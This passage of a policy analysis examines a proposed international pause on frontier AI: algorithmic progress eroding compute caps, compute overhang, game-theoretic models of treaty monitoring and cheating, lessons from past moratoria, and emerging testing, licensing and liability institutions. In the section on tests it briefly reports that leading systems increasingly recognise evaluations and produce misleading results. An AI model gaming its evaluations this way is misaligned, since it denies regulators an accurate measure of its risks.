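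Better algorithms also make a compute threshold less strict each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which gives the latest published estimate, pools four earlier ones and finds that the computation needed for a fixed task falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. If MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP took effect today, a lawful run a year later could achieve what now takes 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and one five years later could achieve what now takes almost 10^26. To keep the ceiling as strict as on its first day, the parties would have to cut it to 10^22 FLOP by the fifth year, an amount of computation that a single H100 chip could do in about four months.

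Tadepalli's figure mainly reflects the cost of running models, whereas a threshold limits training. For training, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, the ceiling would have to fall to 10^19 FLOP after five years, which the same chip could perform in under three hours. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) forecast about twentyfold over the following year. Even at Tadepalli's slower rate, developers could probably already match GPT-4, released in March 2023, with a training run below MIRI's ceiling.

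These rates come from years when developers were also making training runs much larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to a few changes that help large runs far more than small ones. The biggest was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. In runs of 10^15 operations, the transformer was about six times as efficient as the LSTM, and in runs thirty times larger it was 26 times as efficient. If future improvements also depend on scale, a cap would block many of them. But the experiments stopped at about a millionth of MIRI's ceiling. Epoch AI also thinks that much of the progress came from better training data, which developers could keep improving under a cap.

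Barnett concludes that governments would need some limits on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. He rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government that refuses inspections can later accept them.

### The jump when limits lift

The chips that pile up during a pause, which worry Davidson in case Plan A collapses, would also speed up a planned restart. AI might then jump to roughly where it would have been without the pause, an effect called compute overhang or hardware overhang. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* concludes that there are none, which leaves little historical guidance. *Cruxes for overhang* expects an outcome between progress resuming at its old speed and progress catching up fully with the previous trend.

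In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how long it takes to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, an estimate borrowed from the AI Futures Project. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A lab that pauses for the first year therefore restarts at double its earlier speed. It reaches the final level in month 23 instead of month 18, so a 12-month pause delays that level by only about five months.

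In the same model, the remaining 18 months of progress would take about one month after a five-year pause. That estimate is too extreme, since extra chips cannot speed up every experiment, but it shows why the restart needs its own rules. One option is to limit the share of computing power used to make AI more capable. After a one-year pause, a lab could keep to its old schedule by using an eighth of its chips for this research instead of half. It could use the rest for safety work or serving customers.

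In Gan's model, a pause followed by a fast restart can still reduce risk if it comes early. A one-year pause at the very beginning lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the lab later spends less time with highly capable but uncontrolled systems. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk. Both results assume that the danger of moving to stronger models rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises faster than that, the early pause could also do harm.

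*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that developers may also use a pause to prepare for the jump if they are confident that the pause will end on a fixed date.

### How long a lead lasts

A government that pauses needs to know how soon its rival could overtake it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) models a leading country and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up the leader's ideas. In the simplest version, its own research adds a fixed amount, a, each month, and diffusion closes a fixed fraction, δ, of the remaining gap.

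If the leader halts with a gap of G₀, the follower catches up after

T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + u), where u = δG₀/a

The ratio u compares the follower's gains from diffusion with those from its own research at the moment of the halt. Suppose the gap is 100 units and the follower initially closes it at 16.7 units a month, which puts it six months behind. If 13.3 units come from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research, u is about 3.9 and δ is about 13%. When the gap has shrunk to 50, diffusion supplies only about 6.6 units a month, because there is less left to copy. The follower therefore slows as the gap narrows and takes 12 months to draw level instead of six.

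Gan assumes the 12 months, taking the figure from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, and works out how much diffusion it would require. That source puts the lead at four to eight months. For catching up to take a year, diffusion would have to supply 94% of the follower's initial progress if the lead is four months, or 58% if it is eight. Nobody has measured the true share. The six-month lag is at least close to the estimate in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which puts American models seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

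### Pausing alone or together

In Gan's main scenario, a country that pauses alone can keep its lead for 12 months. If it continues safety research throughout, the modelled chance of a global catastrophe is 29%, compared with 80% in a race. If both countries pause for the year, the chance is 27%. The rival's participation reduces the risk only slightly in the first year, but it allows the pause to continue beyond that. The modelled risk is 7% after a two-year mutual pause and 2.3% after three years.

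These figures start from the AI Futures Project's judgement that unrestrained development by the leader would carry a 75% risk. They also assume that all danger ends when either country reaches the final level, perhaps because it uses its AI to stop the other's dangerous work. If the follower also continues to the final level, the risk is 99% in a race, 94% after a one-year pause by the leader, and 79% after a two-year mutual pause. Most of the benefit shown in the more hopeful figures depends on what the winner does with its AI.

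### What each country gains by pausing or cheating

Gan then treats the treaty as a game in which each country can pause or secretly advance. Each values survival at 1 and control over the future at another 4, which they would share equally if both paused or both raced. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A country that pauses along with its rival can therefore expect

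0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

The other results follow in the same way:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race. But whatever the other does, each gains by advancing, so without monitoring they race.

Monitoring can change this if a country that catches its rival in time restarts its own programme. The cheater then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. For cheating to be no better than the 2.5 from honest pausing, the chance of being caught in time has to be at least 32%. The time available is the response window. In Gan's main example, the leader's window is the follower's catch-up time minus any delay in restarting, and for now that delay is zero. If inspectors make an average of m findings a month when someone cheats, and the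 window is w months long, deterrence requires

m ≥ 0.383/w

With a 12-month window, m has to be about 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. As the window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster.

Governments will also accept only so much monitoring. In Gan's model, each country's payoff is 1.5 higher if both pause than if both race, but monitoring at level m lowers that payoff by 27m. Neither country will therefore accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The monitoring needed reaches this limit when the window is 6.89 months long, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, the treaty leaves at least one country worse off than if both raced.

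This standard of deterrence would not satisfy MIRI. At the minimum level of monitoring, 68% of breakouts would still succeed, although a rational government would have no reason to attempt one. At the highest level that both countries would pay for, inspectors would catch slightly less than half of all breakouts in time, even on the first day, when the window is longest.

### When the agreement stops being worthwhile

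During the pause, the visible gap between the two countries stays the same. But their computing power keeps growing, so the follower could close that gap faster if it cheated. Gan's results for a planned three-year pause are:

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of the treaty after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
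| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country. Catch-up time reaches the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the two countries would do better by racing than by paying for enough monitoring. If the leader needed a month to restart its programme after a finding, that point would come at month 14.8, and if it needed two months, at month 10.9.

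Negotiators could extend the agreement by requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research. In Gan's simulation of a three-year pause, this cuts the risk by about a third. Applying the same cut in the game makes the treaty more valuable, so cooperation can last until month 25.5.

Cheaper monitoring helps more. At half the cost, cooperation remains possible until month 31.8, when too little of the three-year pause is left for a cheater to catch up before the planned restart. At double the cost, the countries would need a window of almost 14 months, so no agreement would be possible even at the start. Research on verification is therefore an urgent part of any plan for a pause, since governments would need the cheaper methods before they could commit to a long one.

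### How far to trust the dates

Gan calls the national payoffs illustrative and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, though these values strongly affect the result. The game assumes milder risks than the simulation, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. If governments believed the simulation, the leader would at first rather let a cheater go ahead than restart the race. Its threat to restart would become credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation would be possible only from then until month 10.4, so the first six months would need some other safeguard.

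The main example also holds fixed, at 12 months, the follower's time to respond if the leader cheats. In practice, the leader's chips would multiply too. If 12 months of full-speed progress were enough to give the leader a decisive advantage, the limit would move from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

Rivals have less time when they are more evenly matched. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too short for an agreement at the baseline cost. The follower in Gan's main example is much weaker, and its own research progresses as if it had only 1.7% of the leader's computing power. If China's programme is stronger than that, the example overestimates how long a treaty could last.

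A breakout may achieve less than this suggests. Even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out the full three years, the leader would still reach the final level first. The follower's temporary lead would matter only if the follower could use it to gain something decisive, such as a military advantage.

Even with enough monitoring, both countries might race. If each expects the other to advance, its best choice is to advance too, as it was without a treaty. The model therefore gives conditions under which a pause could hold, but does not predict that governments would choose one.

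### A pause of five years

Under Gan's main assumptions, the incentive to keep a five-year pause would run out more than three years before the pause ended. Halving the cost of monitoring would not preserve the incentive for the full five years. Extending Gan's equations to month 60 gives a catch-up time of about one month, and monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of the baseline for cooperation to last until then. A five-year treaty therefore needs a planned way to strengthen inspections or slow the growth of chips.

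Plan A, which would pause from 2035 to 2040, has the advantage of slower chip growth. It projects a hundredfold increase between 2033 and 2040. If growth is steady, that implies about a 27-fold increase over the pause, compared with a thousandfold in Gan's scenario. At Plan A's rate, the limit would come after about three and a half years instead of at month 18.9.

But Plan A would also hold both countries to the same ceiling on capabilities, so a cheater would have no gap to close. Gan separately considers how much secret progress would make a breakout decisive between equal rivals. If six months of full-speed progress were enough, no agreement could work at the baseline monitoring cost, but if it took 12 months, cooperation could last until month 12.4. Gan also assumes development freezes when AI has just automated software engineering, while Plan A would stop at the level of top human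 experts, where a secret project might advance much faster. The plan's inspections and its threat to destroy a violator's data centres would have to make up for this.

### Whether a cap on chips would stop the clock

In Gan's model, the catch-up time shrinks only because the follower's research capacity grows. If chip stocks stopped growing, the catch-up time would stay above 12 months for as long as the pause lasted. If computing power doubled every three months, cooperation would end at month 10.9.

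A limit on chip production would not have to be that strict to help. By month 18.9 in the main scenario, computing power has grown about ninefold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If factories kept their output at the present level, the total stock would be only five or six times as large after five years. Under Gan's other assumptions, cooperation could then last the full five years, provided the follower's share of the chips did not rise.

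Better algorithms could still shorten the catch-up time. Gan assumes that research productivity rises only when AI becomes more capable, which a pause prevents. But if better algorithms multiplied what researchers get from each chip by 2.5 every year, as in Tadepalli's estimate, they would match a ninefold increase in chips after about 28 months.

It is uncertain how quickly algorithms would improve with a fixed stock of chips. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) study the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In their model, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of task length, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. If so, a cap on chips would slow algorithmic progress too. They project that if OpenAI's spending on computing slows, AI that can complete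 month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

Their model assumes that AI researchers cannot speed up progress without more chips. Tadepalli finds such an acceleration in 49% of simulations, though he does not treat that figure as a forecast. If it happened, a secret project could keep improving its AI with the hardware it already had, and a cap on chips would not stop its progress.

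## What earlier moratoria led to

Even a pause that holds does little good unless people use the time to write rules or do research. Governments and scientists have halted other activities for that purpose since the 1950s. Rules followed some of these halts, but others collapsed first, and still others continued long after their original purpose had gone.

| Activity | Length of the halt | What the time was for | What followed |
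|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 to February 1975 | Judging the hazards and agreeing precautions | Provisional rules in 1975, US guidelines in June 1976 |
| Nuclear tests | November 1958 to September 1961 | Negotiating a complete test ban | A collapse, then a partial ban in August 1963 |
| EU approvals of modified crops | About 1998 to May 2004 | Passing stricter laws | New laws by 2004, a WTO ruling against the halt in 2006 |
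| Fishing in the central Arctic Ocean | June 2021 to at least June 2037 | Finding out whether fishing could be sustainable | Joint research, no fishing rules yet |
| Commercial whaling | 1985–86 season to the present | Reassessing whale stocks and catch limits | A way to set catches, but no scheme for using it |
| Antarctic mining | 1977 to the present | Negotiating rules for mining | Rules in 1988 that never took effect, then a ban |
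| Deep-sea mining | No agreed halt, only calls for one | Filling gaps in the science and finishing a mining code | An unfinished code |

### Seven months for genetic engineering

In July 1974 a committee of biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. The committee worried, for example, that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions.

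*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment to match the estimated risk. The safest experiments needed only ordinary good practice, such as wearing a lab coat and not eating at the bench. The most dangerous permitted experiments needed air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. Riskier experiments also had to use bacteria weakened so that they would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed on hold, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

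The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976. It modeled them on the Asilomar rules, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, and began to relax the guidelines within a few years.

The scientists at Asilomar admitted that their first estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive". They could restart their experiments anyway because containment let them work safely before they knew how dangerous the organisms were. Plan A's guarded data centres would serve the same purpose for AI at the level of human experts. Nobody has equivalent containment for superintelligence, so a seven-month conference on it would probably end with the dangerous experiments still on hold.

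The pause also required little sacrifice. It was voluntary and covered only part of the field, and the scientists involved expected to return to work soon. It did not stop the Soviet government from setting up a secret programme in those years to use genetic engineering in biological weapons. The public had little say in the pause, but in the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own halt on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT until a citizens' panel had examined them. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, draws lessons for AI from biotechnology and nuclear weapons and concludes that experts policing themselves is "never enough".

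### The nuclear test moratorium

President Eisenhower announced in August 1958 that the United States would stop nuclear tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three governments hurried to test more weapons that September and October, before talks on a permanent ban began in Geneva.

The 1958 test-ban talks had a promising technical basis. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how scientists from both sides had met that summer to work out how to detect secret tests. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They left open who would staff the posts and who could order an inspection when a tremor might have been a bomb test.

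The negotiators spent years on those two points. New American data suggested that underground tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. The data turned out to be wrong, but meanwhile they strengthened opponents of a ban. The two sides had moved closer by the spring of 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and the chance of an early agreement disappeared. In the early 1960s, American officials usually asked for 20 inspections a year, while the Soviet Union would accept about three. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have found his country "in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, in which a government refuses inspection because of what else it would reveal.

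The promise not to test had also weakened. Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, though it did not. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that American military leaders wanted to resume testing when President Kennedy took office in 1961. Khrushchev faced similar pressure from his military, and on 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of more than 40 tests over two months.

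According to *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, American officials believed that the Soviet build-up at the northern test site had probably begun only that July, but that weapons designers had been working hard since 1958. A ban on large AI training runs that did not cover research would leave a similar opening. A government could improve its methods throughout the pause and then need only a few weeks of visible preparation before a breakout.

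In a March 1962 speech, published by the White House as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, Kennedy said he had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He also rejected keeping American laboratories ready to test at any moment, because good scientists would not go on preparing for experiments that might never happen. The United States had resumed underground tests within about two weeks of the Soviet Union's return to testing, but it did not resume atmospheric tests until late April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union resumed. That delay was partly by choice.

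In Gan's model of an AI pause, a slow restart like this makes cooperation end sooner. AI companies could probably restart faster than the weapons laboratories did, since most proposals let them keep using their training chips to run existing models.

The halt may also have postponed tests more than it prevented them. From 1953 to 1958, the three powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests, or about 38 a year. The two superpowers then tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The later figure includes underground tests, and a crisis over Berlin probably added to it, but it still suggests that testing can speed up after a moratorium breaks down.

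The treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It left out underground tests, so nobody had to agree on inspections. Once the three governments had accepted this limit, they settled the text in less than a month. Fallout from the superpowers' tests dropped sharply, a large gain for public health, but both countries kept developing weapons through underground tests. According to the Nuclear Museum, the State Department acknowledges that the treaty had little practical effect on weapons development. Negotiators did not finish a complete ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

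It is hard to say how much the moratorium contributed to the 1963 treaty. Three years of talks had shown the two sides exactly where they could not agree, but the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave both leaders a new reason to settle.

### Europe's undeclared halt on modified crops

In the late 1990s the EU stopped approving genetically modified crops without a formal decision to do so. *European Communities* (Howse and Horn, 2009) describes a political decision to halt approvals until a stricter system was in place. According to InforMEA, a UN-backed portal on environmental law, a WTO panel found that five member states, the European Commission or both were holding up the applications.

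The EU passed the laws it had been waiting for. A 2001 directive tightened risk assessment, and two 2003 regulations required companies to label genetically modified food and trace it through the supply chain from April 2004. The next month, the Commission approved imports of a modified sweetcorn, which ended the halt.

The argument over the crops continued after the rules improved. By June 2005 the EU had cleared only two products for import, according to the campaign site GMWatch's *WTO decision delayed by complexities of GM issue* (2005). Since 2015 the EU has let member governments ban the cultivation of approved crops for reasons other than safety, and more than half have done so in all or part of their territory. An AI treaty could meet the same difficulty when development resumes, with some governments refusing to allow a system even though it had passed an agreed safety test.

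The United States, Canada and Argentina, which export modified crops, had meanwhile complained to the WTO about the halt, which they dated from October 1998, according to ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*. The EU denied that there was a moratorium. In September 2006 the panel found that a moratorium had lasted from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused "undue delay", according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, counts 24 delayed products. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium* notes that the panel did not decide whether the crops were safe, and did not deny the EU's right to assess them.

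The ruling came more than two years after approvals had restarted, so it did not shorten the halt. Still, a government that stalls applications without announcing a policy has no stated purpose to defend and no deadline for reviewing the halt.

### An Arctic fishery that did not exist

Ice used to make fishing in the central Arctic Ocean impossible. As it began to melt, nine countries and the European Union agreed not to start commercial fishing there until they knew more. They signed the agreement in October 2018 and it took effect on 25 June 2021, according to Arctic Portal's *Agreement to Prevent Unregulated High Seas Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean*. Gisclair's *5 Things to Celebrate in New Central Arctic Ocean Fisheries Agreement* records that the United States, Russia and China are all parties. NOAA Fisheries, the US government's fisheries agency, puts the area at about 2.8 million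 square kilometres, roughly the size of the Mediterranean.

The *Agreement to Prevent Unregulated High Seas Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean* has the most detailed plan of all these halts for using the time. It gave the parties two years to set up a joint research programme and a data-sharing protocol, and three years to agree rules for exploratory fishing. They meet at least every two years to review the science and consider whether to negotiate a permanent system for managing fisheries. If they create one, ships can fish under its rules.

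The agreement runs for 16 years and then renews automatically for five years at a time, unless a party objects. Important decisions need consensus. A state determined to fish could therefore block new rules, object to an extension and be free of the agreement's limits in 2037. Nobody can tell yet whether this will happen, because the parties have not had to give up much to comply.

*The Central Arctic Ocean fisheries moratorium* (Calderwood and Ulmer, 2023) calls the agreement a "rare example" of precaution in managing fisheries. The agreement also shows that the United States and China can both join a precautionary moratorium with research deadlines. But they gave up almost nothing, because commercial fishing there was unlikely to become viable in the near future, as the parties themselves wrote.

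### Whaling and Antarctic mining

The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Scientists did not trust the figures for whale stocks. The Commission promised to assess the effects of its decision and consider new limits by 1990.

The Commission's Scientific Committee designed a procedure that calculates a safe catch from past catches and estimates of whale numbers, and tested it in simulations that allowed for large errors in both. The Commission was slow to adopt it, and the Committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest in 1993. The Commission accepted the procedure in 1994 but would not use it without a wider scheme of inspectors and observers. Talks on that scheme broke down in 2006.

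By then many member states did not want commercial whaling to resume, even if the catch was sustainable. Norway had already restarted in 1993 under a formal objection to the moratorium, and Iceland followed in 2006. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters. People who wanted sustainable whaling think the Commission broke its promise, while those who wanted to save whales consider the moratorium a great success, since several populations have recovered.

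The moratorium on Antarctic mining followed a similar course. In 1977 the countries that run the Antarctic Treaty system agreed to hold off on mining while they negotiated rules for it. They finished a mining convention in 1988, but it could not take effect without Australia and France, which both claim Antarctic territory. Both governments turned against it in 1989, a year of two well-publicised oil spills, one of them in Antarctica. The treaty states instead signed a protocol in 1991 that bans mining and has been in force since 1998. From 2048 any government with a vote in the system can call a conference to review the ban, but the conference could lift it only if binding rules on mining were in force.

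MIRI's supporters can take some encouragement from this history, because both halts have lasted about four decades or more, much longer than the five-year pause in Plan A. Opponents can cite the same history as evidence that a temporary halt becomes permanent once enough governments prefer it. However, neither activity became much easier to do in secret during that time. Whaling still requires a ship, for example. AI training is becoming easier to hide because training a model takes fewer chips every year.

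### The unfinished code for deep-sea mining

Rocks on the Pacific floor contain nickel, cobalt and other metals. The International Seabed Authority decides who may mine them in waters beyond any country's jurisdiction. It has been working on a mining code since 2000, according to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026). The rules for exploration are complete, but negotiations on commercial mining will continue into 2027.

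By the end of July 2026, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or precautionary pause until scientists know more, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Other members want the mining code finished so that mining can begin. Members still disagree about how to price environmental damage, share any profits and compensate countries that mine the same metals on land.

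In 2021 Nauru, which sponsors a mining company, used a clause in the law of the sea that gave the Authority two years to complete the mining rules, but the deadline passed in July 2023 with the rules unfinished. Waiting may even have slowed the research. Companies with exploration contracts collect much of the data on the seabed, and many have spent far less than they planned, which they blame on the lack of mining rules.

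The United States, which has never joined the Authority, is preparing to bypass it. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits, including those for international waters. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, expects a decision on its application by mid-December 2026 (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Conservation groups sued in September over an earlier step in the process, arguing that officials had withheld documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

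On 19 November the US government also auctioned two leases in its own waters off American Samoa. Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reports a bid of $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre. According to the campaign group Seas At Risk, in *US moves ahead with first deep-sea mining leases* (2026), the leases allow surveys but not yet mining, and no company has begun commercial deep-sea mining.

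A country that stays outside the Authority may still have legal duties. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) argues that customary law requires the United States to prevent pollution from seabed mining and assess its effects beforehand. These duties might limit how the United States mines, but they would not give other countries a veto. The American position on seabed mining is a bad sign for an AI treaty, because a code that 172 states negotiate for decades can lose much of its value if one powerful state ignores it.

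### What separates the cases

Low commercial stakes seem to help moratoria a great deal. Nobody was fishing in the central Arctic, nobody had found an Antarctic deposit worth mining, and genetic engineering had no practical uses when biologists paused it. The commercial stakes in AI are very high, and companies have already spent heavily on chips that MIRI's ceiling would stop them from using to train better general models. A ban on superintelligence alone would be somewhat closer to the Arctic case, since nobody sells it yet, although investors are paying for progress towards it.

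A halt is also easier to arrange among few parties, which somewhat favors a halt on AI, since most of the leading developers are in two countries. But the test moratorium collapsed with only three members, so having few parties does not guarantee that a halt will last.

The 1963 treaty shows most clearly why visibility matters. Governments banned the nuclear tests they could detect from a distance and allowed underground tests, because they could not agree on inspections. If AI negotiators did the same, they would ban very large training runs and leave research alone. Developers could then keep improving their methods, much as weapons designers kept testing underground. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* similarly argues that nuclear controls took the form states would accept, even when stronger ones were available.

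Earlier moratoria have a poor record of meeting deadlines. The whaling commission and the seabed authority both missed theirs, and the halt on nuclear tests outlasted its original year without producing a treaty. The default after a missed deadline may matter more than the deadline itself. The whaling ban stays in force unless three-quarters of the votes go against it, while one objection can end the Arctic agreement in 2037. Similarly, if the research for an AI treaty were unfinished by its deadline, a pause with a planned restart would end by default, while a prohibition that lasts until safety is shown would continue.

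It also helps to put one body in charge of writing the rules, but that body needs the power to adopt them. The NIH, which could attach its guidelines to its own grants, and the EU, which could pass laws without every member's consent, each produced rules within a few years. The process was slower for the Seabed Authority, whose council needs consensus to adopt a mining code, and for the Antarctic convention, which needed the approval of particular governments. No international body is yet in charge of writing rules for AI. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would both have to agree, which makes it more like the slower cases.

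Whaling fits none of these explanations well. The industry was small, few countries still hunted whales, and large ships are hard to hide. The commission had a deadline and a scientific committee that completed its task, but its members did not agree that whaling should ever resume. At Asilomar, almost everyone wanted to get back to work, so they had a strong reason to settle on rules.

Supporters of an AI moratorium disagree about whether superintelligence should ever be built. Plan A aims to reach it eventually, while some people who would sign the same treaty may never want anyone to build it. If they don't settle this before the pause begins, researchers could deliver everything the treaty required and governments could still refuse to use it.

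### How much seven cases can prove

These cases are well known partly because something dramatic happened in them, and a different selection might suggest different lessons. RAND, an American research organisation, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and only two of those overlap with the halts described here. Seven cases are also too few to separate the effects of five features, which can combine in 32 ways if each is either present or absent. The features also tend to occur together. The Arctic fishery, for example, had both low stakes and a research plan with dates, and governments may have accepted the plan only because the stakes were low.

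It's also uncertain whether the halts produced the rules that followed. The EU might have passed its labelling laws even if approvals had continued, and the NIH had already set up its advisory committee when biologists met at Asilomar. A fairer test would be whether rules arrived any later for similar technologies that nobody halted.

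## The governance to be built during a pause and the terms for ending it

Before governments let developers restart large training runs, they would want tests that can identify dangerous models and a regulator able to refuse permission. They would also want outside auditors, a duty to report accidents, rules on who pays for damage, international inspectors, and scientists whom rival governments trust. Supporters of a moratorium expect people to build all this during the pause. As of late 2026, parts of it exist, mostly within single countries or the EU.

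### Tests and safety cases

Almost everything else depends on testing, because a regulator can't reject a dangerous model without a way to recognise one. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a panel of 40 experts, calls the institutions that could assess AI independently "embryonic". The panel found that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure them. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested and producing misleading results. The panel wants testers to examine each system together with its tools and users, since a model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous with access to a company's network.

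The US government does some testing of AI models, but only by agreement with their developers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has evaluation agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give officials up to 30 days' access to a frontier model before release. The order does not mention testing, and it is unclear whether the Center's evaluators would take part.

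Nobody has yet agreed what a safety case for a frontier model must contain. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer writes a report explaining why it considers a new model's risks acceptable, but largely defines "acceptable" itself. The parties to a treaty would have to agree on a common definition, which tests count as evidence, and who may reject a weak argument.

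### Licences and audits

The leading AI countries do not require a licence for a large training run, and the American order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. The EU has gone further than the United States. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, get access to the models to evaluate them, and order developers to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a developer €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion.

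These powers mostly concern models that companies offer in Europe. They give the Office little control over a model that an American company trains in Texas and uses only in its own laboratory, though AI might first speed up AI research inside such laboratories. The Office may also be too small. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain judged its planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose AI by 2030.

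Independent audits are only beginning. In July 2026, Illinois adopted the first US state law requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can be no more demanding than the standard it applies, so if a developer writes its own safety framework, the auditor may be able to confirm only that the company followed its own rules.

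### Incident reports and liability

California and New York have passed laws requiring AI developers to report accidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and from January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The two states have worked together on defining an incident, as Tanner and colleagues report, because regulators cannot compare figures they collect in different ways.

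No treaty obliges a Chinese developer to tell American officials about an accident, or an American developer to tell Chinese officials. Reporting rules would also have to cover models that nobody outside the company has seen. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July meeting at which one participant pointed to a breach of internal data at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI researchers had caused the breach while testing unreleased models.

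Liability gives companies a financial reason to prevent harm, but a court first has to decide who caused it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that it may be hard to tell whether to blame the AI system, its user, its owner or its manufacturer. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made it easier for victims to sue over harm from AI, but a 2024 directive extends the EU's rules on defective products to software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Liability works best for harm that a company can afford to pay for, and it would do little to deter a company from risking human extinction, because no one would be left to sue it.

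### Inspectors and a scientific body

There is no international AI inspectorate. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has about 350 inspectors, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. The United Nations panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. An AI agency would therefore have trouble recruiting as many inspectors as the IAEA, and might have to draw them largely from the two countries they would inspect most.

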